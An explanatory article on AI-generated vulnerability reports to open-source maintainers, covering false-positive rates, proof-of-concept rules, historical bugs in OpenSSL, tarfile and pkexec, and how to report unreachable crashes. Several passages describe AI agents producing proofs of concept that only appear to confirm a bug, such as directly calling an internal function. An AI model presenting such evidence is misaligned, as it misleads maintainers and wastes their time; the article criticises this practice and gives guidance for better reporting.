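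One of the 81 is an example of a good report. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported that a malicious server could make curl use freed memory during an upload and, under difficult conditions, run code on the user's machine. The report included a Docker image, a packaged environment in which the maintainers could reproduce the whole attack. They confirmed the bug within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

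### What the 89% from ISC counts

The 89% false-positive rate for AI-generated reports that people often attribute to ISC comes from a bug bounty for BIND that opened on YesWeHack in December 2025. By April 2026, the bounty had brought in 150 reports. ISC had accepted 8, dismissed 134 (89%), and was still investigating the other 8. ISC had dismissed 94% of the reports it had finished investigating.

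ISC calls all 134 false positives, but its list of common problems includes real issues that other protections already block, minor defects that nobody can exploit, and behaviour that is part of the design. ISC doesn't say how many of the 134 belong to each group. A report of a real but harmless defect would count as a false positive at ISC and as "just a bug" at curl. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the definition. The November batch had an error rate of 9% (4 of 45) by curl's definition, but it would be 89% by ISC's, since 40 of the 45 weren't vulnerabilities.

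The figure also doesn't measure AI specifically, because ISC didn't sort the reports by whether a model had written them. ISC still considers the program a good benchmark because it coincided with the spread of AI tools. The platform attracts people who want rewards, and a few of them wrote most of the successful reports. The reports date from before mid-April 2026, so the figure doesn't describe today's models either.

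### Why a working PoC is not enough

Maintainers want reporters to do more of the checking because reports have become so cheap to produce. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000 in engineers' time.

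In May 2026, GitHub tightened its bug bounty rules, and a complete submission must now include a working PoC that demonstrates concrete security impact. GitHub closes reports of issues on its published list of ineligible issues, which can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* (2026) reports that GitHub engineer Jarom Brown still welcomes findings from AI tools if the sender has verified and reproduced them. ISC was considering a similar requirement in April.

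Such a rule removes untested reports but not false confirmations, because the direct call to `copy_name` also compiles, runs and crashes. A maintainer who runs it will see exactly the promised output. An agent that has to deliver a PoC may write one like this. ISC warns that language models will "happily generate a test that proves nothing".

curl's November batch shows both effects. Every finding came with a reproducer, and only one finding was completely wrong, so running the code probably did help to keep out invented bugs. But 40 of the 45 findings still weren't vulnerabilities. A reproducer can't settle whether a strange combination of options matters to anyone or whether the documentation already describes the result.

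GitHub also asks for evidence of impact beyond a crash. This suits a website, because an outside attacker has to send requests and can't call a function inside the server's code. ISC makes a similar point about BIND, a complete application that anyone can start and test. With a library, the reporter has to write the program that calls it and can introduce the flaw in that program, deliberately or not.

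A library's maintainers need a narrow rule. They could ask for a PoC that uses only documented functions on an unmodified release, with a list of preconditions and how an attacker meets each one. Django's rules come close. The team asks for a minimal project or code snippet and the versions tested, and tells reporters to leave out severity scores and long background sections, because it wants to make those judgements itself and finds that long analysis slows it down.

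A strict rule would also discard version B's overflow if the report came with a direct-call PoC. Stenberg explains in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that without a reproducer, maintainers have to write one to test the fix. So a bad PoC for a real bug leaves them with most of the work, and they may reasonably ask the reporter for a better one before closing the report.

### Slow and wrong rejections

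Shubham Shah, a security researcher who co-founded Assetnote, complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and fix real flaws. He says that some programs he has contributed to for a decade treat him like a stranger with no record, and that he can't see himself continuing to send them his best research. Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to move to invitation-only programs.

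Others point to what they spent. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the mailing-list thread mentioned earlier, Markus Klyver wrote that whoever submits a bug has to make sure it is real. ROI AI (2026) replied that it had spent a significant part of its paid AI quota on a dozen reports, much of it on verification, and called this a donation to the project. The two positions are compatible, because verification helps maintainers only if it checks the right thing. An agent can use a large quota confirming many times that a direct call crashes.

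Poor-quality reports cause some of the delays in handling vulnerabilities. ISC promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but in April 2026 the confidential issues that its own developers had opened were 25 months old on average. ISC thinks these issues are probably valid and can't find time to investigate them because of outside reports. Django's team warns that a decision can take several weeks and puts bulk submissions on hold. In July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with a support contract so that its maintainers could rest.

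Maintainers also get verdicts wrong, or at least change them. According to his email of April 18, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday and decided the same day that it was just a bug. The rejection rates above are based on maintainers' own verdicts, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities maintainers dismissed by mistake. A tired maintainer who knows that every confirmed vulnerability means an advisory and a CVE has an incentive to reject reports.

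curl assigns its own CVE identifiers, but a reporter who disagrees with a decision can appeal to MITRE, which oversees part of the CVE system. The first such dispute against curl concerned web addresses with a dot in front of the host name, such as `https://.example.com/`, for which curl wrongly accepted certain certificates. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused a CVE, because such names don't work in the DNS and an attacker would need access to the local system. The reporter appealed to MITRE in February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with curl on June 24, more than four months later.

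Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so a wrong rejection is easier to challenge. Each report first gets the tag `vuln:ASSESS`, and anyone can comment while the maintainers decide. If they choose `vuln:NONE`, they treat the issue as just a bug but will reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument. Repeating that the program crashes is unlikely to convince them, but a reporter has a better chance by citing documentation that permits the call causing the crash, or an existing application that makes it.

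## Deciding what to do with a crash that is unreachable today

Version A's overflow can't happen because line 20 of `read_record` rejects long names and nothing else in the project calls `copy_name`. Someone could make it reachable by editing line 20 or adding a second caller. An "unreachable" verdict can also be wrong from the start, even when experienced developers agree on it.

### A bug that OpenSSL fixed as harmless

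In April 2015, Huzaifa Sidhpurwala of Red Hat and Hanno Böck independently told the OpenSSL project about a memory error in its code for ASN.1, a data format that certificates use. Böck had fuzzed every input he could find in the `openssl` command-line tool, including those an attacker would hardly ever control. His crash came from a feature that turns a text file into ASN.1 data. Böck writes in The Fuzzing Project's *Old OpenSSL bug turns out to be a security issue (CVE-2016-2108)* that neither he nor the OpenSSL team considered the bug a security issue, because it seemed highly implausible that anyone would use this feature on a stranger's file.

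The faulty function, `i2c_ASN1_INTEGER`, belonged to the general ASN.1 encoder, which other programs use too. It wrote outside its buffer when encoding a "negative zero", which is zero stored as a negative number. OpenSSL (2016) explained that its parser doesn't normally create such values when it reads ASN.1 data, so an attacker couldn't trigger this bug by itself. An agent comparing the crash condition with the callers' conditions could easily have reached the same conclusion.

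OpenSSL fixed the bug on April 18, 2015, and released the fix on June 11. On March 1, 2016, a second bug, found with libFuzzer, appeared on the public issue tracker. The parser could misread a very large tag, the number that marks a value's type, as a negative zero. On March 31, David Benjamin of Google reported that the two bugs together were a vulnerability. If a program read untrusted ASN.1 data and then encoded it again, an attacker might be able to make it write outside the buffer. OpenSSL published its advisory on May 3, 2016, more than a year after the first reports, and rated the vulnerability as high severity.

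The older versions contained both bugs, so the crash had been reachable all along. The 2015 verdict was based only on the feature that Böck had fuzzed, but programs that read ASN.1 data and encode it again could also run the faulty encoder. OpenSSL still describes each bug as harmless by itself, so this case fits defnull's exception for bugs that greatly increase the impact of another bug.

Because the developers fixed the first bug anyway, everyone who had installed the June 2015 release was safe before the second bug became public. But someone who copied only the fixes labelled as security fixes into an older version could have left out the fix for the first bug. Böck concludes that people should be careful about claiming that a bug isn't relevant to security. One wrong judgment doesn't show how often such judgments are wrong, and nobody writes advisories about the bugs that stayed harmless.

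### Later changes to the code

A crash that was correctly judged unreachable can also become reachable when the code changes. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a bug in the H.264 video decoder of FFmpeg, a widely used media library. The decoder counted the slices of a video frame in a 32-bit number but stored them in a table of 16-bit numbers, where 65,535 had a special meaning. A frame with 65,536 slices produced that number by accident, and the decoder wrote outside its memory. The type mismatch dates from 2003, but a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it exploitable. An agent that dismissed the mismatch in 2009 might have been right, but only until that reorganisation.

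Something similar could turn version A into version B, for example if a developer adds the 16-bit conversion to silence a compiler warning. A check inside `copy_name` would contain that mistake:

```c
static int copy_name(const uint8_t *src, uint32_t n)
{
    char name[64];
    if (n > sizeof name) return -1;     /* new */
    memcpy(name, src, n);
    printf("%.*s\n", (int)n, name);
    return 0;
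}
```

The last two lines of `read_record` then become `return copy_name(data + 4, n);`. With this patch, version B rejects the 65,604-byte file that used to crash it. The patch changes the return type of `copy_name` because with the simpler fix, keeping it `void` and stopping early, `read_record` would return 0 and report success for a name it had never printed.

Such checks can be very small. SecureWorld also describes a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system since 1998 and let a remote attacker repeatedly crash any machine that responded over TCP. The fix, OpenBSD's *025 sack.patch* (2026), adds one lower limit and one test for a null pointer. The null test would have looked redundant to anyone who trusted the comment just above it, which reads "At this point, p points to the last hole on the list."

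### Callers outside the project

The same OpenSSL advisory covers two overflows in public functions. `EVP_EncodeUpdate`, which converts binary data to text, could overflow if a program passed it a very large amount of data. The developers first thought some of OpenSSL's own functions were affected, then found that they all limit the length before calling it. `EVP_EncryptUpdate` had a similar flaw, but the developers examined every use inside OpenSSL and believed none could overflow.

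OpenSSL still issued a low-severity CVE for each, because other programs may call the functions directly with large amounts of untrusted data. The advisory mentions no rule against large inputs, so a program that passes one breaks no precondition. The crash is therefore reachable, even though OpenSSL's own code never triggers it. As in the FlatBuffers case, checking only the project's own callers isn't enough to decide whether a crash in a public function is reachable.

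Outside programs can call an internal function if they declare it themselves, as the PoC does with `copy_name`. The patch prevents this by making the function `static`, which limits it to its own source file. This doesn't slow the program down, but it would break any outside program that depends on the function.

### Rules that many callers break

Python's `tarfile` module unpacks tar archives, which bundle many files into one. An archive can contain a link named `foo` that points to `/etc`, followed by a file named `foo/passwd`. Unpacking it with sufficient privileges replaces the system's list of user accounts. Gustäbel (2007), the module's maintainer at the time, filed this as a security issue in *tarfile insecure pathname extraction* on August 28 and attached a patch. Two days later, he reclassified it as ordinary behaviour, writing that the module followed the relevant standards and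 that there was "no known or possible practical exploit". He also added a warning to the documentation about archives from untrusted sources. Gustäbel (2014) repeated that callers must check such archives before unpacking them.

Many programs extract archives with Python's `tarfile` module without checking the file paths inside them. In September 2022, researchers at the security company Trellix estimated that the resulting path traversal flaw affected about 350,000 open-source projects. PortSwigger's *Python path traversal bug from 2007 still present in 350k open source* quotes one of them as saying that attackers could use the flaw to run code "in most cases". According to SecurityWeek, Trellix had classed about 61% of 300,000 files that use the module as vulnerable, then applied that percentage to nearly 590,000 repositories. The estimate is rough, because the percentage of vulnerable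 projects may differ from the percentage of vulnerable files, and some of these programs probably open only their own archives. But even a tenth of it would be about 35,000 projects that use the module unsafely.

*Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a Red Hat developer's proposal for changing the module, explains why the warning had failed. The documentation told callers to inspect archives but not how, and inspecting them correctly is difficult because each link the module unpacks can change where later files end up. The developer accepted that Python behaved as documented but considered this irrelevant. The proposal lets callers either trust an archive completely or apply one of two filters. The stricter filter has been the default since Python 3.14.

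An attacker can exploit the `tarfile` flaw only if a developer uses the library carelessly, but a rule for callers gives no protection if the attacker is the caller. In January 2022, the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in `pkexec`, a Linux program that runs with administrator rights whichever user starts it. Programs normally receive their own name as their first argument, and `pkexec` relied on this. A user could start it with an empty list of arguments, which made it read and write past the end of the list. *PwnKit* (2022) calls the flaw easy to exploit and notes that every major Linux distribution installs the program by default. The day after the disclosure, Matthias Schmidt pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that a blog post had described the behaviour in December 2013, apparently without its author realising the consequences.

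No rule guaranteed that the first argument would be present, and a commenter in the Linux kernel Bugzilla notes that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, deliberately left that requirement out. Before an agent dismisses a crash for violating a precondition, it should therefore check who is responsible for meeting that precondition. If an attacker can call the code directly, the code has to enforce its own preconditions.

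### Reasons to leave the code alone

The most common objection to fixing unreachable crashes is the time it takes. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, estimate that a developer needs between one and eight hours to evaluate a vulnerability report. If Amusuo and colleagues had reported all 1,696 crashes that their agent judged impossible, evaluating them at one hour each would have taken about 42 working weeks, spread over many projects. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that the bottleneck is now working out which possible bugs are real, rather than finding them. He quotes William Woodruff, who handles well over a dozen reports a week, many of them about genuine defects whose effect on a typical user is unclear.

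Extra checks can also slow a program down. One comparison hardly matters in `copy_name`, which prints a line of text on every call, but it might in a function that a video decoder runs for every pixel. Some preconditions are impossible to check, such as that the pointer passed to LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane` points to a complete image object. An assertion can avoid the slowdown because release builds can leave it out. It stops test builds when a new caller breaks the precondition, but it doesn't protect users of release builds without it.

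A stricter function may break programs that rely on the old behaviour. In 2008, Michael Kerrisk asked the Linux developers to refuse a null pointer in place of an argument list, as several other systems do. One of them replied that old programs might depend on it and concluded, "I still don't think we should fix it". After the `pkexec` flaw, the developers tried to refuse empty lists too, but existing programs soon failed, so they had the kernel insert a single empty string instead. Kerrisk's change would not have prevented the attack on `pkexec`, because it would still have allowed an empty list.

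New checks can have bugs too. OSV's *PSF 2025 7* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, reports that attackers could bypass Python's new archive filters and create links that pointed outside the destination directory. Before the filters existed, the documentation made callers responsible for preventing this. Because the filters were meant to prevent it, the bypass was a vulnerability in Python.

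Mass-produced patches add to maintainers' work. During the `tarfile` discussion, one developer recalled that the pull request they received had "silly bugs". Pygments, a tool for colouring source code, received the same pull request twice, although the code wasn't security-sensitive. An agent that can write many hardening patches quickly should ask maintainers whether they want any before sending them.

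A hardening change can also get a CVE it doesn't need. The flaw in `pkexec` already had a CVE when NVD's *CVE 2022 49264* listed the kernel's change to its handling of empty argument lists as a second resolved vulnerability. The kernel change is useful, but it protects against bugs in other programs. Its CVE still creates the work for security teams that Stenberg complains about, and some companies may rush out an update. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect more pressure of this kind from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets short deadlines for manufacturers to report and repair vulnerabilities, with heavy fines for missing them.

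Most of these objections concern reports and labels, and don't apply to a well-tested one-line check that a maintainer is happy to have. A patch is easiest to justify if the function writes to memory, the check adds little overhead and nobody can list all the callers. For other crashes, the people who run the agent can store each dismissed crash with its harness and the lines of code that make it unreachable, and have the agent reassess it whenever one of those lines changes. For version A, an edit to line 20 would trigger a reassessment, which would find the bug in version B. This wouldn't have helped OpenSSL in 2015, because its code already contained both bugs and the crash was reachable without any later edit.

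### What to do with each result

| Result | Example from the record library | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable: an input crashes an unmodified build through an entry point, and every caller keeps the contract | version B with the 65,604-byte file | Report it privately with the input, the command and the affected versions. Add a patch and a test if possible. |
| Reachable only if a caller breaks the contract | `read_record` with a false size | Don't report a vulnerability. Open a public issue or propose a documentation fix if the rule is missing, unclear or often broken. |
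| Unreachable: the code rules out every value that causes the crash | `copy_name` in version A | Offer a hardening patch and call it that, or do nothing. Keep the reason on file. |
| Undecided | version B, after fuzzing only with files of up to 4,096 bytes | Say that it's undecided, list what was tried and name the open question. |

The second row applies only if the attacker isn't the caller who breaks the contract. The `pkexec` flaw belongs in the first row.

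A project's policy takes priority over the table. For example, curl now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* advises reporters to set up a secure channel before they send a PoC. Valsorda doubts that secrecy still helps much, since attackers can run the same models and find the same bugs. That may be true of easily found bugs, but a reporter can't know whether an attacker has found this one, and a private email takes no more effort than a public issue.

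If nobody has found a way for a reachable crash to cause harm, the person reporting it should say so. After the `pkexec` flaw became public, Ferrante ran every program on his system that runs with its owner's privileges, giving each an empty argument list. Several programs in the shadow-utils package, including `su` and `chsh`, crashed on a null pointer. He reported the crash with a short patch and wrote that there seemed to be no way to exploit it.

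Undecided crashes are the hardest to handle. If only the maintainers can answer the open question, such as whether the contract allows a certain argument, it's reasonable to ask them, and the agent should do so privately if a "yes" would make the crash a serious vulnerability. If the question is whether some input exists, the maintainers don't know either, so the agent should keep searching or put the crash on file.

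### A report for version A

For version A, the agent could send this as a public issue:

```
Subject: Optional hardening: copy_name() relies on read_record()
         to limit n

This is not a vulnerability report. In version A, no record file
can trigger the overflow described here through read_record().

copy_name() copies n bytes into a 64-byte buffer (record.c:9) without checking n. The attached poc.c calls it directly with n = 100, and AddressSanitizer reports a stack-buffer-overflow.

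Why a file does not trigger it
  read_record() is the only caller in the source tree
  (record.c:21). Line 20 rejects every n above 64.

Tests with recdump (unmodified source, clang, AddressSanitizer)
  n = 5,     file of 9 bytes:       prints the name
  n = 100,   file of 104 bytes:     rejected
  n = 65600, file of 65604 bytes:   rejected

Not checked
  Programs outside this project that declare copy_name()
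  themselves. The function is not in the public header, but it
  is not static either.

Possible change
  The attached patch makes copy_name() static and has it return
  -1 if n is above 64. It would guard against a later mistake in
  line 20. You can close this issue if you do not want the check.

Use of AI
  An AI agent found this and drafted the report. A person read
  the code and repeated all four runs.
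```

The claim that no file can trigger the overflow is based on line 20. The three test files only confirm that the program behaves as expected from the code. OpenSSF also asks for an estimated severity score in its guidance, but this report omits one because it describes no harm to score.

The agent also doesn't claim in the report that `copy_name` is safe. It has shown only that `read_record` never passes `copy_name` a length above 64 in this version, and it has disclosed that it didn't look for callers elsewhere. A maintainer who knows of a program that calls `copy_name` directly can see from the third-to-last paragraph where the analysis stops.
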